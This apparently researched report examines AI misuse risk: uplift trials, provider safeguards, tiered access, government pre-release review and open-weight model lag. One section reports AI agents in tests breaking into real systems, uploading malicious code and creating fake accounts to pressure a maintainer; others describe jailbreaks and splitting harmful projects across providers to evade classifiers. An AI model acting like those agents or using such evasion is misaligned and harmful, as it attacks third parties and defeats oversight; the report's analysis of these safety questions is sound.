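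AI advice has not always worked. According to The Decoder, one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Advice that is right only some of the time is much more useful to an armed group, which can lose 18 people and still send the other eight into battle, than to an individual, who may not survive the first attempt.

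Some specialists doubt that AI will change terrorism much. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center argues that many anticipated threats are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The cases so far fit this view. However, terrorists may have preferred simple technology because complicated technology required experts. If an AI agent can do the experts' work, some methods that terrorists used to avoid could become cheap and reliable too.

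### Trials with beginners

Cases like these don't show what the same person would have achieved without AI. Researchers can test how much AI helps by giving it to some beginners and not to others, then comparing the results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025, without the usual filters for dangerous biology. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble the process of making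 a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

The main result was that AI made no measurable difference. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

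Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the evidence, they estimate that AI makes success in a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

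The models were least useful for work that required exact answers, often giving participants the wrong genetic sequences or recommending the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because beginners learn more about handling a pipette by watching someone do it. Participants with AI had a lower opinion of it by the end, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

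AI made a much bigger difference to work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology problems that bear on biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The groups of beginners were also small. Ten people without a scientific background did most of the written questions, and 47 with programming experience did the rest, typically one task each.

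The models often scored higher alone than with a beginner's help, perhaps because the beginners ignored good answers or asked poor questions. A more experienced user could presumably get more out of the same model, and so could a beginner who let it do the work. A beginner can do this only for problems on a computer, because laboratory work still requires someone to handle the cells.

Both trials used models from 2025, which are now far behind the best. A newer model would probably help more, and might make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences. It's harder to say how much it would help a beginner with hands-on work.

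*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a third study, which tested planning. In this Amazon project, 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional attackers. Some used an unreleased model, some used only a search engine, and others started with the search engine and then revised their plans with the model. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI. Gupta and colleagues counted the uplift as "material" only if some measure of quality rose significantly, and by at least a tenth of its scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising.

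| Type of weapon | AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | no |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | no |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | no |

The third column gives the chances for AI-assisted plans, using the lowest of the expert panels' average estimates. The plan in the nuclear scenario was to smuggle material, not to set off a bomb.

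In the chemical case, more than two-thirds of the plans contained instruction that experts rated as good as their own, yet the plans were not materially better than the ones people wrote with a search engine. Good instruction may add little when it is already online, or when the writer does not know how to use it. The rule was also strict, so a "no" means the researchers could not confirm an uplift, and a smaller one may exist. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts had to guess the chances of success. Amazon retrained the model and improved its filters before release, and reports that it no longer crossed the threshold when tested again.

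There is much less controlled evidence about hacking than about biology. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) describes a student with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on problems from a national competition. The agent let the student try many strategies quickly, but the study had only one participant and no comparison group working without AI. Evidence about hacking comes mostly from a growing collection of real cases, whereas evidence about biology comes mostly from trials, since hardly any biological attacks are known.

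### What each kind of evidence measures

According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities by early 2025. That summer, only four of 77 beginners with AI completed the main laboratory tasks. These results can both be right, because the first measures how well a model answers questions and the second measures whether beginners can do laboratory work with AI.

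Let *a* be the share of people who succeed at a task with AI, and *b* the share who succeed without it. One simple measure of uplift is the ratio:

uplift = *a* / *b*

A trial estimates both shares. In the laboratory trial, the ratio for the central tasks was 5.2% / 6.6%, or about 0.8. A real incident shows that at least one person succeeded with AI, so *a* is greater than zero, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed or what *b* would have been. A benchmark measures neither share, because it tests a model without a user.

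Hong and colleagues, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, say there is too little research on whether AI models with high benchmark scores help people do better laboratory work. Their own trial suggests that the scores can be a poor guide to how much a model helps.

Tests of whether a model will answer dangerous questions have a similar limit. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make, and three in five failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the test measures what a model provides, "not whether a person could act on it". In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office found that four leading chatbots would produce viable plans for terrorist attacks. Its investigators, like the experts in the Amazon study, had to judge whether a plan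 was viable without trying it.

Even a perfect trial would measure people's ability to make a virus but not their willingness to use one, and forecasters seem to allow for this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

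### Agents that broke in during tests

The attackers in all these cases meant to do harm, but an agent can also attack somebody when its user had no such intention. The most striking examples of 2026 came from the AI companies themselves. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into hundreds of computer systems belonging to American and Australian companies and government bodies that year.

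In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four break-ins by its own models during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

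The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July, when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that this did not make the model attack less often, although newer Claude models attacked less.

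These incidents combine carelessness with misalignment. The testers were careless to give a capable system a goal without reliable limits. But the models also carried on when a careful human hacker who began to suspect that the target was real would have stopped.

A private person who runs an agent overnight is in a worse position than a company because nobody else checks the set-up, monitors the agent's connections or reads its logs. If the agent breaks into something, its owner may find out only when the victim complains, as may have happened to the Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a gym's booking system. The institute's replay suggests that a written warning may not be enough to restrain an agent. A technical limit, such as cutting off access to the open internet, would be safer, but many tasks people want agents to do require that access.

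However, the break-ins are weak evidence of how often this will happen in ordinary use, because the testers had asked the models to hack something and had reduced the safeguards. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a website or book a table gives it much less reason to attack anyone, and normally leaves the provider's safeguards on. Having a security team would not entirely solve the problem, since organisations with plenty of security expertise made these mistakes.

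### The cases nobody sees

Researchers probably know about only a small part of the crime people commit with AI. OALABS obtained its logs because the amateur had put his agents on someone else's server, according to Help Net Security. Cisco Talos also relied on hackers' mistakes. A provider can search its own records but decides what to publish, and it has no records of what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

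This affects which criminals researchers see as well as how many. Suppose 100 amateurs and 500 professionals use coding agents for crime. One amateur in ten leaves a log where researchers can find it, but only one professional in a hundred does. Researchers would find ten amateurs and five professionals, and might conclude that most AI-assisted criminals were amateurs, even though five-sixths were professionals. The known cases are good evidence that people with little skill can now commit crimes that used to require more skill. They are much weaker evidence of how much such crime has grown, or who commits most of it.

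A very large attack would be hard to miss, but investigators might not learn that AI had played a part. Juelich wrote in December 2026 that the known cases had not yet reached the scale of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts warn about. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, told Harvard Gazette in October that there had not yet been a major biological or chemical incident, but he mentioned an attack in India in which somebody had consulted AI models about making poisons such as ricin.

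In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, in which Casper, Juelich and two co-authors try to anticipate the first major attack. They define a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and they end with nine falsifiable predictions. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the first such attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards, because a developer that uses every available protection can make a closed model very secure.

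An attack through a well-protected closed model would prove this wrong. But after a disaster, people will be tempted to say that any failed safeguards were poor, so the test is fair only if they judge the safeguards by what was known beforehand. The hacking cases do not settle the question because, although the amateur and most of the hackers Cisco Talos studied used closed models, their crimes were far below the threshold.

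Casper also forecast that an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, because open-weight models have stayed about six months behind the best closed ones. A benchmark could confirm this within days of a model's release. Casper also expected a period of disruption in cybersecurity, which a benchmark could not confirm because it depends on who downloads the model and how well prepared their targets are.

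## What can a provider control when the model runs on its own servers?

A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every request and sends every answer, so it has several chances to stop misuse. Suppose a freelance security tester asks Claude Fable 5 to find flaws in a client's booking software and write code that exploits one of them. The client has agreed to the test and wants proof that the flaw is real, but a thief who plans to rob the client could send an identical request. Anthropic has to tell the two apart or, if it can't, decide how much help to give them both.

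### From opening an account to calling the police

The checks begin when the user opens an account. An ordinary subscriber may give little more than an email address and payment details, but companies ask for more when a user wants looser restrictions. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, need a passport or another official photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. This ties the account to a real person, whom the company can ban by name. It can't reveal what the person intends or stop them from handing the account to someone else.

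One user can easily open many ordinary accounts. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how competitors try to copy a model's abilities through thousands of fake accounts. Companies may also know less about their users than a government would like. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

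Once the user is logged in, the model itself may refuse a request. It can consider the whole conversation, including the reason the user gives, but it cannot confirm that a client agreed to a security test. Anthropic reports that an outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and that Fable 5 complied with none of them. Each request was a single message, though, and a real break-in takes many. The amateur hacker from Ethiopia rarely met a refusal, so much of the work can evidently pass for ordinary programming.

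Classifiers separately check both the requests and the answers in the same exchange. They make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin reduces what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. A minor jailbreak only lets through a request from the margin, which was probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets dangerous help with one specific thing, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Before the launch, outsiders who were offered a reward spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says somebody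 will probably find one eventually. It hopes to make the search so slow and expensive that it can spot an attempt before it succeeds.

No classifier could tell the tester from the thief, because their words are identical. Fable 5's classifiers therefore block both. Anthropic then passes the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the latest version, Fable 5.2, still sends security requests to Opus 4.8 but sends biology requests to the newer Opus 5. The tester still gets a useful answer, but the thief gets no more than any customer could get from the weaker model.

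How much protection a provider gains by sending a user to a weaker model depends on the gap in ability between the two models. Days after Fable 5's release, the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the jailbreak did little harm, but it also means that sending a thief to a weaker model doesn't limit what they can do on tasks of this difficulty.

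A provider can also review an account's requests together. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability to be stored for 30 days, so that it can detect attacks that unfold over many requests. For example, it could notice an account working through a dozen companies' login pages in a week, even though a question about any one of them would be unremarkable. But some attacks take much longer than 30 days. In Righetti's model of biological attacks, most science graduates who could currently succeed would need a year or more, and Anthropic would normally have deleted their early requests by then.

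Storing requests also reduces honest customers' privacy, since they may be sending the model medical records or unreleased designs. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns businesses that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now "adjacent concepts". Anthropic says it logs every time an employee looks at the data and does not train models on it. It has also developed a system in which a business keeps the records on its own cloud storage and its own staff do any human review. This suits a bank that worries about a rogue employee, but it would be useless if the customer were the attacker. That may be why Anthropic offers it only to enterprises, which leaves private subscribers with less privacy.

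If a review finds misuse, the company can close the account, but the person may open another or move to a competitor. The company can also tell the police, who have powers that it lacks, such as searching a home for weapons. OpenAI banned the account linked to the Tumbler Ridge killer but did not report it to the police. The company had to choose a rule for everyone whose account looked similar, and nearly all of them may have been harmless, so the case for reporting was less clear then than it looks in hindsight.

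### Why most alarms are false

The difficulty is that attackers are so rare. Let *m* be the number of malicious users and *h* the number of honest ones. Suppose a filter flags a share *t* of the malicious users and, by mistake, a share *f* of the honest ones. Then:

share of flags that are correct = (*m* × *t*) / (*m* × *t* + *h* × *f*)

The table uses invented figures to show the same filter applied to two groups. The filter flags 99% of malicious users and only 0.1% of honest ones, which would be excellent.

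| | All users | Users of one sensitive capability |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Malicious users | 1,000 | 500 |
| Malicious users flagged | 990 | 495 |
| Honest users flagged | about 1 million | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.1% | 33% |

The filter is equally accurate in both groups, but the results differ because one user in a million is malicious in the first group, compared with one in 2,000 in the second. If the company reported every flag to the police, it would accuse about 1,000 innocent people for each real attacker in the first group, but only two in the second. If an employee needed ten minutes to review each flag, reviewing the first group's flags would take 83 people a year, while one person could review the second group's in about six weeks.

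A company should therefore use mild, automatic responses for all users, such as sending a request to a weaker model, and save identity checks, human review and police reports for the few capabilities that could do the most damage. This approach can miss dangerous people who never use those capabilities. A school shooter needs no help with hacking or virology, so a company that reviewed only those subjects would probably not have noticed the Tumbler Ridge account.

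A second check helps a great deal if it uses different information from the first. Suppose the company ran a second test, as accurate as the first, on everyone the first had flagged among the billion. About 980 attackers and 1,000 honest users would still be flagged, so about half the flags would be correct. This works only if the two tests make independent mistakes. A second classifier that reads the same messages will probably flag the same innocent phrases. Proof that someone works for a hospital's security team is new information, which is a strong argument for asking users who they are.

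Real filters flag far more than 0.1%. Fable 5's classifiers were triggered in up to 5% of sessions at launch, and since attackers are rare, nearly all of those sessions must have belonged to honest users. This rate is tolerable when a flag only leads to a weaker answer, but it would not be if each flag led to a ban. Even so, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had already faced a backlash over blocked requests and had acknowledged that the new safeguards would block some harmless ones.

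Anthropic has since cut the number of interventions. In August it reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about symptoms or lab results, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). With Fable 5.1, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions over security. In early tests, Fable 5.2 reduced blocks by about a further 55%, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

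Some of this improvement came from better classifiers, and some came from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in software, which Fable 5 could not, but it still may not write exploits for them. Allowing more immediately reduces false alarms but also lets attackers do more, and readers can't tell from the number of blocks alone whether the classifiers or the policy produced the improvement. By contrast, Anthropic responded to the June jailbreak by training a new classifier that stops the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99% of cases, and accepted that it would interrupt ordinary programming more often.

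### Access for people who have passed a check

Tiered access means giving stronger or less restricted capabilities only to users the company has checked. Anthropic's version began with the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, through *Project Glasswing* (2026). Members included firms such as Apple, Cisco, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose the members and paid for up to $100 million of their use of the model. By June the members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

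Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed a week later, are the same model with different safeguards. Anybody could use Fable 5, while Glasswing's members got Mythos 5, which didn't have the restrictions on hacking. In October Anthropic opened a three-tier system that others can apply to, and moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier.

OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. It checks individuals' identities automatically, and has since added higher tiers for people who can show that they defend computer systems for a living. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, businesses can request access for a whole team. The top tiers include GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained further for security work.

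Both companies also have programmes for biology. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised model for approved organisations, and Anthropic has begun to give life scientists access to Mythos. The table compares the main programmes.

| Programme | Who can apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
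| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | The same, plus proof of expertise and stricter security | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | The same, plus authority to test critical systems, with US government involvement | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and organisations | Identity, and further proof of security work for higher tiers | Fewer refusals, and GPT-5.4-Cyber in the top tiers |
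| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with business contracts | Purpose of the research, controls against abuse, secure systems | A model specialised in life sciences |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Vetting in partnership with the US government | Mythos, with safeguards suited to professional research |

Approved users still face limits. OpenAI forbids trusted users from stealing data, creating malicious software or testing systems without permission. Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and physical damage in every tier, and it can withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic's security programme loosens only the safeguards on hacking, so a security tester gets no extra help with biology.

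Biology is more tightly controlled than computer security. The Decoder reported that GPT-Rosalind was at first available only to American organisations doing research with a clear public benefit, though OpenAI opened it to the rest of the world in September. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a second OpenAI programme, which lets vetted organisations use the company's general models for biology if they explain who they are and what they plan to do. Neither programme admits individuals. This excludes fewer honest people than it would in computer security, because most serious laboratory work happens inside institutions, while individuals do much of the good security work on their own.

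Righetti's estimates give a rough idea of how much vetting could reduce risk in biology. In these estimates, an AI system that helps everyone raises the yearly risk from 0.16% to 1.13%. If the system helped only people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and nothing changed for anyone else, the risk would rise to 0.27%. Vetting would then prevent almost nine-tenths of the increase. This figure is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody gets past the vetting or finds the same help elsewhere.

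A credential check tests identity and competence, but not motive. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher suspected of the anthrax attacks, would presumably have passed one. A trusted user can also lose control of an account. Anthropic therefore requires organisations in the upper tiers to confirm that they run background checks, use company-controlled devices and replace their access keys at least every seven days. It mostly relies on their word for this.

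### Who gets left out

The freelance tester would struggle to qualify. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover breaking into a client's system, and client work needs separate approval. The tester could apply for Red Team Access as a one-person firm by showing an industry credential, such as recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without such a credential needs at least two certified testers, so somebody new who works alone can't use the strongest model for this job, though they can still use the weaker ones.

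Anthropic's caution here is understandable, since firms are easier to deter than individuals. But independent researchers find many of the flaws that firms miss, and a thief who gets help elsewhere doesn't face the same restriction. The basic tier at least offers these researchers some access quickly, since Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days.

Countries face a similar problem. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from only 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States. People elsewhere benefit when Apple or Google fixes a flaw in software used worldwide, but those fixes don't protect the systems that only their own hospitals or tax office run, which may have the fewest people to defend them.

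A provider can widen access by selling what the model finds without letting customers direct it. Anthropic's Claude Security uses Mythos to scan a customer's code, report the flaws and check whether anyone has fixed them. Enterprise customers can use it without joining the verification programme. Anthropic also lets approved firms build defensive products on its models, provided that their customers can't steer the model or see its raw output. A thief can do much less with a tool that only lists repairs, although a list of flaws in someone else's code would still be valuable. These products mostly reach businesses that can afford them. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a $35 million fund to secure open-source software, which would help people who can't pay, wherever they live.

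### Harmful work in harmless-looking parts

A person can divide a harmful project into tasks that each look like homework or routine programming. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time may flag none of them. Reviewing the whole account can reveal the project, but only if all the tasks went through that account and the provider still has the records. If the user spreads the work over several companies, no company has enough of it to recognise the plan.

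This is a serious weakness, but it matters less for beginners than for experts. Someone who divides up a project has to know what the parts are, which ones would raise an alarm and how to combine the answers. Beginners turn to AI because they lack this knowledge. Experts have it, but they gain less from the model. The protection provided by beginners' lack of knowledge would weaken if a downloadable model became good enough to plan the division for them, since they could then send the harder parts to a stronger model.

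Companies have started to share some of what they learn. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon researchers' method would score low on added ability because older models could do the same thing. Anthropic has also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.

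Such sharing means that a trick discovered at one company stops working at the others, but it does not reveal when the same person is using all of the companies' models. To detect that, companies would have to compare their users' identities and requests, which would create a record of what much of the population asks AI systems in private. This would be hard to justify for ordinary users, because even an excellent filter produces so many false alarms among a billion people. It would be easier to defend for people who have applied for the most dangerous capabilities, because they are few and have already agreed to extra checks.

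### Government checks before release

The controls described so far depend on the company's own decisions. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to let officials examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The first version allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, but the White House postponed the signing over worries about American competitiveness. Developers can decline to take part, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any intent to create a compulsory licence or permit. The order also directs agencies to prioritise prosecuting people who carry out cyberattacks with AI (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*).

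Ten days later the government used a compulsory power instead, applying export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been on sale for three days. The order led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. Anthropic says the government was reacting to the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, but Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports a concern that a group linked to China had got access to Mythos. If the newspaper is right, the failure was in the restricted programme rather than the public filters, which would be a reason to doubt how well tiered access keeps people out.

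On 26 June, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations, and it lifted the controls four days later. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, also on 26 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release. The scheme is therefore formally voluntary, but a developer that ignores a request now knows that the government can impose controls like those on Mythos 5.

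Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if officials applied the same standard to every developer. The company had an obvious interest in making this argument, but its point about the standard is sound because every current safeguard has narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a clear and open process.

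The episode also shows that testing before release can miss weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the government learned of a new way round them within three days of release. In a month, official reviewers can find that a model is unusually dangerous or that its classifiers are weak, but they can't anticipate what millions of users will try, so a developer also has to repair its safeguards quickly after release. Anthropic has promised a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock.

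In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlines a law that would go much further than the June order. Leading developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company, and the government could block risky training. Amodei also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. People close to the administration have opposed the outline. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition.

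Sacks has a point, since a large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small one. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the most to lose from a disaster, already let outsiders test their models. But if vetting is voluntary, a small provider can decline it, and a person whom the larger companies have banned can become its customer.

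## How soon can individuals run such models themselves, and what protects people then?

A person banned by every provider can still download an open-weight model and run it where no company can watch. The best downloadable models are weaker than the best restricted ones, so a provider's checks delay access to the strongest abilities. The length of that delay depends on how quickly those abilities spread to downloadable models, and how much it helps depends on how fast everyone else can prepare.

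### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the spread through "compute efficiency", meaning how good a model a developer gets for each dollar of computing. It improves because chips do more calculations per dollar and because researchers find training methods that need fewer calculations. If a developer spends *i* dollars, *f*ₕ converts the money into calculations and *f*ₐ converts the calculations into performance:

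performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

As both functions improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper and more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect. Developers with the most money therefore keep reaching new abilities first, even while older abilities spread to everyone else.

The number of calculations a dollar could buy from AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. About every nine months, better methods halved the number of calculations that one image-recognition test required. Together, these rates halve the cost every six and a half months, which would cut $1,000 to about $6 in four years. The actual cost of reaching 93% accuracy on that test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

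Suppose a new ability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost keeps halving at this rate.

| Training budget | Wait before it buys the same ability |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | none |
| $100 million | 22 months |
| $10 million | 3.6 years |
| $100,000 | 7.2 years |

After 22 months, a developer with $1 billion can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start, so the leading developer may be as far ahead as before. That lead helps a hacker's victim only if somebody uses the stronger model to defend them.

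Individuals don't have to wait seven years, because a company can pay for the training and then publish the weights. Their wait therefore depends mostly on how far the companies that publish weights are behind the leaders.

### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses this index to compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. The average lag since January was four months, compared with three in an October 2025 estimate.

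Government testers have reached similar results. In July, CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. The model matched a closed model from six months earlier in overall ability and one from four months earlier in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

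The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a larger gap on the private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This suggests that some open models are better at familiar tests than at new problems.

| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 2026 average | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
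| General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

GLM-5.3's results show that a single test can mislead. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Z.ai had trained it specifically to find flaws, and it trailed both models on a test of exploiting them. Six months is a reasonable working figure for hacking.

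That figure may not hold after a sudden advance. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Most of these models are too large for a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. Osman (2026) forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would fit on one such card in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the leading models, so a home user would be about two years behind.

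An attacker doesn't need to own the hardware, though, because renting is cheap. AISI had each model attempt a long simulated attack on a company network. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

### What defenders can do in six months

Let *L* be the lag in months between a restricted model and an open one with the same ability, and let *D* be the months defenders need to prepare. If a company gives vetted defenders early access, they can start at once, and their margin is:

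margin = *L* − *D*

If they have to wait for the public release, the margin shrinks by the length of the wait. The table shows what would happen if a restricted model gained a new hacking ability in January 2027 and *L* were six months. It assumes that the public release comes two months later, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos-class models in 2026.

| Date | Who can use the ability |
|---|---|
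| January 2027 | The developer and vetted defenders |
| March 2027 | Paying customers, with safeguards |
| July 2027 | Anyone who can rent a server, with no effective safeguards |
| Between July 2027 and January 2029 | Anyone with a good gaming card |

Whether a six-month lag is long enough depends on how quickly each defender can act. A browser maker that needs one month to find and fix the flaws would finish five months early, while a hospital that needs two years to replace its old equipment would be exposed for 18 months.

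These dates also depend on some company choosing to publish its models. *L* would grow if the leading Chinese developers kept their best models closed, and it could fall to zero if a leading American developer published its best model or someone stole and published it.

### Safeguards inside an open model

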